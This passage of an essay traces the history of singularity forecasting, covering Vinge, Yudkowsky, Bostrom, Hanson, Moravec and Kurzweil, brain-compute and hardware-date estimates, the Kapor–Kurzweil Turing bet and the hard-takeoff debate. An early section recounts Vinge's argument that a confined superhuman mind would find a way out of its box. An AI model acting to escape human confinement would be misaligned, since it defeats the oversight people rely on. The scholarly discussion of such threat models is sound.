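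Vinge gave two reasons for thinking that prediction fails beyond this point. One was the experience of science-fiction writers, who found that careful extrapolation now led to a near future they could not describe. The other was the nature of superhuman minds, which would communicate far faster than speech permits and could copy, merge, enlarge or shrink parts of themselves. He thought ordinary ideas of good and evil might not apply to them, because those ideas assume separate minds with stable boundaries. He also thought an immortal mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it had been.

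Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, the captives would find a way out. He also thought that strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. This argument from competition assumes that governments could not agree on rules and enforce them.

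Vinge also described how he could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case computers of the time could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the result would be a golden age but also the end of progress.

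### Amplify people or build the machine first

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier way to reach superhumanity than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a human mind. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He recommended better tools for group work, treating the Internet as a combined human and machine system, and research on direct links to the brain. He thought a link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. One through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but would need a huge web of precisely placed electrodes.

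He also proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played such a match in 1998. For some years a person with a program could beat the program alone, but programs later improved until the human partner added little. This is discouraging for anyone who expects amplified people to keep pace with machines, although chess is a narrow task with clear rules.

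Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer route to the singularity, but he concluded that he couldn't say it was. Amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

Others wanted to build the machine as soon as possible. Singularitarians believed people should bring the singularity about deliberately, and Yudkowsky, still in his teens, was the most forceful of them. In 1998 he had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date rather than a prediction. He declared allegiance to the singularity first and humanity second, because he thought superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is right and doing it. He admitted that he could be badly wrong if morality depends on the observer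 instead of being a kind of truth.

His argument also requires that a mind that discovers what is right will want to do it. Bostrom denied this in the same year, remarking that a superintelligence might have no purpose except to turn the universe into park benches. In 2003 he changed the example to paperclips. By then Yudkowsky was working on how to give an AI friendly goals, and Bostrom cited him when proposing that friendliness should be a superintelligence's top goal.

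Bostrom still wanted superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued that it should come before advanced nanotechnology, which could destroy civilisation through war or terrorism. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could protect people from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both.

Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first and completely removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 90%. But if hurrying raised the risk from superintelligence to 28%, the chance would fall back to 72%. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" therefore conflict, and on this argument hurrying makes sense only if it adds less risk than it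 removes.

### The critics of 1998

The most probing early criticism came from people who shared the transhumanists' interests. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson wrote that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. A two-week debate followed on the Extropians' email list.

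More had no doubt that human-level AI was possible, but he questioned whether it would quickly lead to much greater intelligence. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and they had not made anyone much smarter. Machines that thought faster would still have to wait for experimental results, and they would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose. He expected a "surge", in which progress accelerates without a sharp break, and thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

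Hanson challenged the feedback loop itself. Many people, he wrote, seemed to imagine an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If every improvement is equally hard to find and the engineer works 1% faster after each one, the steps get shorter, and infinitely many of them take only 101 times as long as the first. If the first took a month, the engineer would become infinitely smart in about eight and a half years. But if each step is also 1% harder than the last, every step takes a month and growth is only exponential, and if each is 2% harder, the steps take longer and longer.

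Hanson thought that difficulty does rise, because people make the easy improvements first. He noted that students learn how to learn, yet the value of further schooling eventually falls, and that computers had made engineers far more productive without making chips improve at an accelerating rate. Ord's equation later expressed this effect as $\beta$, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Hanson's examples are good evidence that $\beta$ is above zero. They are weaker evidence about a world in which machines replace the engineers, since a person with better tools still has to do the work that the tools cannot.

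In posts to the list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued over whether faster processors mean faster progress. Hanson observed that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to matter. Once their total power was thousands or millions of times that of all human brains, problem-solving ability might rise by a similar factor, provided that machines had methods as good as people's. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its existing rate, the economy would double about every two years, which would be extraordinary but too slow for the transformation in days or months that Vinge had suggested.

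Vinge reduced his claim that the future was unknowable to the claim that it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and said he had never meant that anything becomes infinite. He also allowed that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human's, with the parts beneath it supplying extraordinary intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object to the weaker claim. Bostrom had shown that the stronger claim was dangerous as well as doubtful, because if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good outcome.

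The dispute over timing went less well. Vinge's case for a very fast transition still rested on the analogy with evolution, and Hanson eventually gave up, complaining that "singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans. Vinge himself hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer. He thought a sudden one might cause human extinction if it came during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superhuman intelligence would win.

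In the exchange with Finney and colleagues, Vinge also ranked the outcomes he considered likely. He put a very fast transition through networks of many small processors first. His second was that no singularity happens at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. His half-serious law for that case was that the best possible performance of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software could do.

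Vinge said he would bet on the law if people went on building large systems by deterministic engineering, but he thought the singularity more likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods. In that case, the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which people train instead of specifying line by line, began to dominate AI research in 2012, fourteen years after he proposed this test. By his test, this counts in favour of a singularity, though he had labelled it more speculative than usual.

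### The charge of secular religion

Critics have long said that the singularity is Christian prophecy in technical language, with uploading in place of resurrection and superintelligence in place of God. The novelist Ken MacLeod had a character call it "the Rapture for nerds" in 1998. Participants in Hanson's discussion said similar things about their own circle. More found apocalyptic and millenarian hopes in the idea and thought its emotional pull was a reason to examine it more closely. The novelist David Brin placed it in a long tradition of clever people putting their faith in transcendence, and added that such people often feel contempt for the society around them.

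Vinge accepted part of this. He suspected he had taken up the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He also warned that Yudkowsky called the singularity both good and inevitable, a combination that had driven many successful ideologies, whether or not they were true.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a broader version of the charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements explain why so many companies treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and that the promise of utopia through AGI descends from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, connects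 the religious and eugenic parts of that history. He wrote *Religion without Revelation* and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

Transhumanists have several replies. Bostrom's FAQ concedes that transhumanism may give people a sense of purpose, as religion does, but says that it relies on reason and evidence and seeks its goals in this world. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes objected to earlier statements of the TESCREAL argument, saying that it treats groups with conflicting politics as one movement and overlooks transhumanists on the left. The disputes of 1998 partly support these replies, because they show that people could share the hope without accepting the forecast. More and Hanson wanted much of what Vinge and Yudkowsky described but doubted that it would come suddenly.

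The origins of a belief can't show that it is false. Whether Solomonoff's equations hold, for example, depends on their assumptions about research, not on what anyone hopes to gain from the result. But motives matter more when there is little evidence to correct a mistake. In this literature, that applies especially to claims that the singularity is inevitable, that it will be good and that it will come within the author's lifetime.

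Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a system built for a particular use against the requirements of that use, they argue, but nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because it has no such list of requirements. A precise definition such as HLMI only partly answers this objection, because people could use it to recognise the machine but not to determine what the machine would have to do, or refrain from doing, to count as safe.

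## 1988 to 2005: dates calculated from computer hardware

The debates of 1998 produced few numbers, but some of the people involved had a way to calculate a date. Moravec had used it in *Mind Children*, and Bostrom and Kurzweil made their own versions. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second a computer needs to do what a human brain does.
2. Extrapolate the price of computing from past trends.
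3. Read off the year in which that much computing becomes affordable.

In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. These dates are only for hardware, so using them to predict human-level AI also requires assuming that the software will be written by then. Much of the later criticism concerns that assumption.

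### From the retina to the brain

A more careful version appeared in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well and had written robot-vision programs that do a similar job.

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
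2. A vision program takes about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes $10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

The weakest number here is the 100,000, which is a ratio of volumes. Moravec also gave neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Those give a ratio of only 1,000 and an answer of $10^{12}$. It wasn't obvious which ratio was better, because nobody knew whether a piece of cortex does as much useful computing as a piece of retina of the same size.

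Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run about $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions per second to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If it were 1/3,000, the same match would imply a brain estimate a hundred times larger, so the check does little to narrow the range.

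The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate. He didn't expect anyone to use one as an artificial person, since it cost tens of millions of dollars and could do scientific calculations that no person could. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

### What a hundredfold error does to the date

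When computing power doubles at regular intervals, even a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only about 6.6 doubling periods. The dates below start from the 500 million instructions per second that, according to Moravec, an individual AI program could use in 1998.

| Brain estimate (instructions per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
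| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{12}$ | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| $10^{14}$ | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| $10^{16}$ | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

Each step down the table multiplies the brain estimate by 100 and adds 7, 10 or 13 years, depending on the doubling time. Changing the doubling time from 12 to 24 months adds even more, nearly 18 years in the middle row and 24 in the last. Forecasters who said that the exact brain estimate hardly mattered were right only if they knew how fast computing would improve.

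Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used a range for the brain's computing power. For the lower end he took Moravec's $10^{14}$. For the upper end he multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly $10^{17}$. He estimated that the world's best supercomputer, whatever its cost, would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The thousandfold uncertainty about the brain therefore added only 11 to 16 years. He didn't trust Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, for more than about fifteen years ahead.

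Bostrom also tried to estimate when the software would be ready. In one experiment, researchers had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, in place of its normal input, and it became sensitive to visual features. He took this and similar results as evidence that most of the cortex starts out as a general learning system. If so, researchers might need to discover only a few learning rules and an initial layout, rather than thousands of separate mechanisms. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would find these by about 2012.

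The paper set out a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the century. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had meant only to present a case, and that he personally gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, by multiplying $10^{11}$ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. His estimate was 200 times Moravec's, but his date fell in the same decade because he expected computing to improve faster and faster.

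Kurzweil had plotted the computing power per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He explained this with two kinds of feedback. People use each generation of technology to design the next, and they spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Progress with any one technique still follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then flattening. He thought a new technique then takes over, as electromechanical calculators, relays, valves, transistors and integrated circuits had done in turn. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips.

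The mathematics is in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let $V$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and $N$ the resources spent on computing:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V, \qquad N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}.$$

If spending stayed constant, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Because spending also grows exponentially, the solution is

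$$W = W_0 \exp\left(\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\, e^{c_4 t}\right),$$

where $W_0$ is a constant. This is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

All of the acceleration in Kurzweil's model comes from spending. The model does not include human researchers, and its equations do not change when a machine reaches human level. Good, by contrast, attributed the intelligence explosion to machines that could design machines. Kurzweil also described machines that would redesign themselves faster and faster, but he did not include this effect in his equations.

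Moravec put the switch into the mathematics. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that $V = e^W$. While a fixed number of unaided humans do the research, $W$ grows steadily and speed grows exponentially. Once computers do all of it, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = e^W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1}{1 - t}$$

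if $W$ starts at zero. Speed becomes infinite at time 1.

Kurzweil knew about such equations, and his appendix shows that several similar growth laws produce a finite-time singularity. He rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy seem to be finite, and because he thought the historical data matched a double exponential. Yet he conceded that independent innovations multiply each other's effects, and he called his own assumption that knowledge only adds to computing power conservative. If the effects multiply instead, his model also goes to infinity. In a later version he added a network effect, which makes the growth rate $W + W \ln W$. This again gives double-exponential growth, as Ord gets from $A \log A$.

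The data may not support him either. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) tested six records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Simple exponential growth failed the statistical tests in all six. A hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date, fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential in most cases. Von Foerster's population curve was also a hyperbola that fitted well, so a good fit is not much reason to expect infinite progress. But Kurzweil could not have determined from the historical record alone which kind of growth to extrapolate.

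Kurzweil's use of the word "singularity" never required anything to become infinite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where density is finite but which is hard to see past from outside.

### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029. He expected the hardware to be ready by then, and the software too, because he thought brain scanning was improving exponentially and scientists would have working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In a Q&A about his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he called human-level AI "just the precursor" and put the singularity itself in 2045.

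In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how Kurzweil got the later date.

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys $10^{17}$ calculations per second. The world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines can do at least $10^{26}$ calculations per second. That matches ten billion human brains at $10^{16}$ each.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys $10^{26}$, and each year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

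Kurzweil didn't count the first of these as a singularity because he thought intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. As AI Impacts objects, he gave no reason why doubling humanity's thinking capacity every year would leave the world recognisable, or why a factor of a billion is the right threshold. His date is also slightly inconsistent with the appendix, where $1,000 buys $10^{26}$ only in about 2049. He seems to have chosen 2045 by judging how much computing would feel like a rupture, rather than deriving it from the curve.

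In the years between, he expected people to merge with the machines. Biotechnology would peak in the 2010s, defeating most major diseases and greatly slowing ageing. Desktop nanotechnology factories would follow in the 2020s, and then robots the size of blood cells would repair the body and connect the brain to computers. By the 2030s, most of an enhanced person's thinking would be non-biological.

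This sixteen-year gap in Kurzweil's schedule matters for the transhumanist hope because it relaxes Moravec's deadline for uploading, giving people time to become part of the superintelligence. But the schedule requires that machines able to redesign themselves take sixteen years to do so. Kurzweil's equations leave out self-redesign, so they cannot show that it would take that long.

### Hardware is not software

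Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. What he and his critics disputed was whether the software would keep up.

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that human-level software required a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need, an effect Allen and Greaves called a "complexity brake". The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that data about the brain might be growing exponentially while insight grew only linearly.

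In his reply, Kurzweil gave an example of software improving faster than hardware. A standard planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only part of that describes the brain.

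Neither point fully answers the objection. The planning problem had an exact definition, so researchers could tell at once whether a new algorithm was better. The genome limits the length of the recipe, but even a short recipe can be very hard to find. We therefore can't infer much from its length about how many years of research it would take.

Moravec's more practical answer was that people find the software once they have the hardware to try it on. He observed that AI programs had been stuck at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because funding per researcher fell about as fast as computers improved. When researchers got faster machines, programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. A vision program could follow a white line with a million instructions per second but needed a hundred million to follow a road.

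Later events favoured Moravec. Brain science did progress slowly, and scientists did not publish the first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, until 2024. Allen and Greaves were right about that, but like Kurzweil, they wrongly assumed that AI depended on brain science. Engineers made progress by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, using backpropagation, a method that Bostrom in 1998 had thought scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons.

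This route exposed another gap in the method, which used the brain to estimate the computing needed to run a mind but not the far larger amount needed to train one. Moravec had partly foreseen this when he imagined factory computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots they trained. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on the computing needed for training, using brain estimates as one input.

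### Which trend, and which brain

The physicist Theodore Modis, in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepted this for single techniques but not for computing as a whole, because he expected another technique to take over whenever one levelled off.

American oil production is a standard example of growth that levelled off. It peaked in 1970 and fell for decades, until shale drilling carried it past the old peak in 2018. This supports Kurzweil's answer that a new technique can renew growth after an old one reaches its limit, but production took 48 years to pass its earlier peak. Kurzweil's forecast needed the next technique to arrive on time, and four successful transitions are a small sample from which to conclude that it will.

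His wider claim, that the pace of change has been accelerating since life began, has another problem because it relies on lists of milestones. People find it easier to name separate milestones from the last century than from the Stone Age, so these lists will tend to show acceleration whether or not there was any.

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several methods of estimating that power. One adds up what neurons and synapses seem to do. Another, which Moravec used, scales up from a part of the brain that a computer can already imitate. Carlsmith found figures from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ would be needed.

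All of Moravec's, Bostrom's and Kurzweil's estimates from 1988 to 2005 of the computing power needed to match what the brain can do fall within or close to Carlsmith's plausible range. But that range spans about 13 doublings, which would take 13 years at the pace Kurzweil reported in 2001 and 33 years at one doubling every two and a half years. The slower pace is the relevant one because the research group Epoch found in 2022 that the performance per dollar of graphics chips had been doubling at about that rate since 2006.

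### How the hardware dates turned out

By late 2026 most of these forecasts had come due.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom: a supercomputer at $10^{14}$ | 2004–2008 | Met by 2005 |
| Bostrom: a supercomputer at $10^{17}$ | 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Kurzweil: a supercomputer at $10^{16}$ | About 2010 | Met in 2011 |
| Moravec: $10^{14}$ in a cheap machine | 2020s | Roughly met |
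| Kurzweil: $10^{16}$ for $1,000 | 2020–2023 | Missed |
| Bostrom: enough neuroscience to build AI from | About 2012 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: working models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Missed |

Moravec's price forecast looks accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It performs about $10^{14}$ standard arithmetic operations per second, though an arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions.

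Kurzweil's forecast was for simplified neural-network calculations, which he expected specialised hardware to do at least a hundred times more cheaply than ordinary ones. The comparison fairest to him therefore uses the card's speed with very low-precision numbers, about $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ calculations a second. That is a sixth of what he had predicted for 2023 at the latest, and about a thirtieth of what his fitted curve gives for 2025. His forecast was too high because he expected the doubling time to go on shrinking below a year, when in fact it grew.

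Moravec had noticed the slowdown by 2009. Grace (2015) reports that he then expected home computers to take another 20 or 30 years to match the brain. The graphics card reached his figure for the brain in about 16 years.

Prices look better if the hardware is rented. In 2015, AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* put Kurzweil's $10^{16}$ operations per second at about $1,000 an hour. Ten years later, a data-centre chip capable of about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations per second rented for roughly $2 to $4 an hour, so ten of them cost $20 to $40, close to a skilled worker's wage. The supercomputer dates also held up, partly because governments were willing to pay for larger machines. Moravec's $1,000 threshold now looks like the wrong test, because a company can spend a very large sum training one system that millions of people use.

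### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil repeated both of his main dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), but his prediction for 2029 has varied. In 2005 he predicted a computer that could pass the Turing test. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes him as promising an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". A program could pass the Turing test and still fall far short of that.

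In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the winnings go to charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules much stricter than Turing's. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Nobody may use another AI to help identify the computer.

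In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that a program had passed a shorter version of the test. Interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time when it was not given that persona. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

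| | Jones and Bergen | The bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Five minutes, shared between both candidates | Two hours with each candidate |
| Interrogators | 284 students and online workers | Three judges whom a committee chooses |
| Candidates | One person, one program | Three people, one program |
| Standard | Interrogators can't reliably pick the person | Fool two of three judges and match two of three people |

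GPT-4.5 easily passed Turing's 1950 standard of at most 70% correct identifications. The result does not decide the bet, because two hours gives a judge time to teach the candidate something new and test it later, or to catch contradictions, and a persona that works for five minutes may not last. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil himself rejected an earlier supposed pass, by the chatbot Eugene Goostman, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

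Under the ranking rule, Kurzweil could also lose the bet even if a program is perfectly human-like. If there are no ties, only two of the four candidates can match or beat two of the others, so a real person in the computer's place would fail half the time. Holding at least three trials per session would help, but under the general rules the committee decides how to combine them. In October 2025 the bet was still open. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

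## 2001 to 2014: how fast AI would pass from human level to superintelligence

Kurzweil left sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, and his equations did not explain the gap. Yudkowsky had already made that gap his main subject in 2001. In a 1996 essay he had used hardware trends to estimate a date of his own, 2021, but Chalmers notes that he later marked the essay obsolete and stopped defending the estimate. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) distinguished two kinds of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In a slow takeoff, AI needs months or years to become more than human, while in a hard takeoff it reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely.

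Yudkowsky also argued that AI designers should prepare for a hard takeoff whether or not one was likely, because an AI whose goals stayed safe through a takeoff of hours would probably stay safe through one of years. He thought they should be cautious in the way a bridge engineer is, who plans for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, and not in the way a forecaster of toll revenue is, who assumes half the expected traffic. This is a good argument for preparing for a hard takeoff, but it gives no evidence about how likely one is.

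### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's forecast of a fast takeoff concerned seed AI, which is AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes weak self-improvement from strong. Human culture is an example of weak self-improvement, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brains that do the learning have stayed essentially the same. In strong self-improvement, each gain also improves whatever is making the gains. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's 2001 work.

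Yudkowsky expected a fast transition first because of hardware. Like Moravec, he stressed how much faster chips are than neurons. An AI might have to use much of that speed to imitate the brain's parallel processing, but he thought it could still do simple, routine thinking far faster than a person. An AI can also add new hardware. By his figures, evolution took five million years to give humans six times the prefrontal capacity of a comparable primate, while computers that double in power every 18 months achieve a sixfold increase in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might also raise the money to buy hundreds of times more computing power at once.

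An AI would also have access to its own code, whereas people cannot inspect their neurons, let alone rewrite them. Yudkowsky compared human programmers to painters without a visual cortex, who have to place one pixel at a time. He proposed giving an AI a sense for code like people's sense of sight, and thought such an AI might beat people at programming before it matched them overall.

Yudkowsky's 2002 list does not include copying, although the usual argument relies on it. He thought a project might prefer to run one large mind. He argued that people solve hard problems in groups because nobody can enlarge a single brain, and that one person's advantage over six chimpanzees is much greater than six people's advantage over one person. Solomonoff instead modeled a growing community of researchers. The effects of one large mind are harder to predict, because there is plenty of evidence about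 how larger groups of researchers perform but hardly any about what a much larger human-like mind could do.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky added that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people place them at opposite ends. An AI that improved steadily might therefore seem hopeless for years and then pass very quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

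Games give mixed evidence on how quickly AI would pass from human level to superintelligence. Chess programs took thirty years to go from playing amateurs in tournaments in 1967 to beating Kasparov. Go programs spent decades at amateur level, but DeepMind's AlphaGo took only five months to go from beating the European champion in October 2015 to beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Progress in AI's ability to do research could resemble either game. Two people whose brains are almost identical by biological standards may differ enormously in the discoveries they make, and takeoff depends on the discoveries.

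Yudkowsky also argued that it would take a coincidence for AI to reach human level and stay there. Something would have to block more hardware, faster hardware and better designs all at once, and at exactly the human level. This is a good argument against a ceiling at human level, but it doesn't show how fast AI would pass that level. In the same paper, he admitted he had no idea how fast progress would be once open-ended self-improvement began. The argument also assumes that the way people build AI doesn't tie it to human level. If a program learns by imitating human writing, there is an obvious reason for its progress to slow near the level of the writers.

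Of these advantages, access to its own code has held up least well. Yudkowsky imagined a mind whose abilities were in its program. A modern neural network has a short program, and its abilities are in billions of learned numbers that neither the engineers nor the network can read in any detail. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that sustained self-improvement requires a system that can form and use an adequate description of itself, and they find no evidence that current models can. They take the idea of a threshold for self-improvement from von Neumann, who thought that machines below a critical size could only build machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones could build more complex ones.

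Zhang and colleagues also use a classification from Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), which separates programs that only change their own code, programs that improve within a fixed method, and programs that get better at improving. They put almost all current systems in the second group. But an AI may not need to read itself to build a better successor, since human engineers have kept training better networks without being able to read the numbers inside them.

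### One machine or many

Hanson had doubted the feedback loop since 1998. He and Yudkowsky argued about it at length in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, and debated it live in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether a single project could suddenly get so far ahead that nobody else mattered, which Yudkowsky called going "foom".

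Yudkowsky based his argument on human evolution. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same parts, and as far as anyone knows, natural selection did not become vastly more powerful while producing it. Yet humans can do far more than chimpanzees, including travel to the Moon. If natural selection, which has no foresight, got so much from a modest change, he reasoned, the returns on improving a mind can't fall steeply, at least below human level.

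Hanson explained the same history by culture. He argued that humans stood apart because they could share what they learned and add to it over generations. A single human with nobody to learn from would achieve very little. If this is right, human progress came more from shared knowledge than from the individual brain, and one clever machine in a basement would be in the same position as the isolated human.

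Hanson found the same pattern in economic history. Farming and industry each brought much faster growth, but no single group kept the gains to itself, and he thought each transition had spread them more evenly than the last. Britain industrialised first, and its neighbours copied it within decades. Hanson's favourite example of self-improvement was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team build tools for thinking, use them to build better tools, and so on. By 1968 the team had a mouse, linked documents and shared-screen editing. Other organisations took up the ideas, and Engelbart's laboratory never pulled ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that this loop was not recursive enough, because every cycle still relied on the same unimproved human brains.

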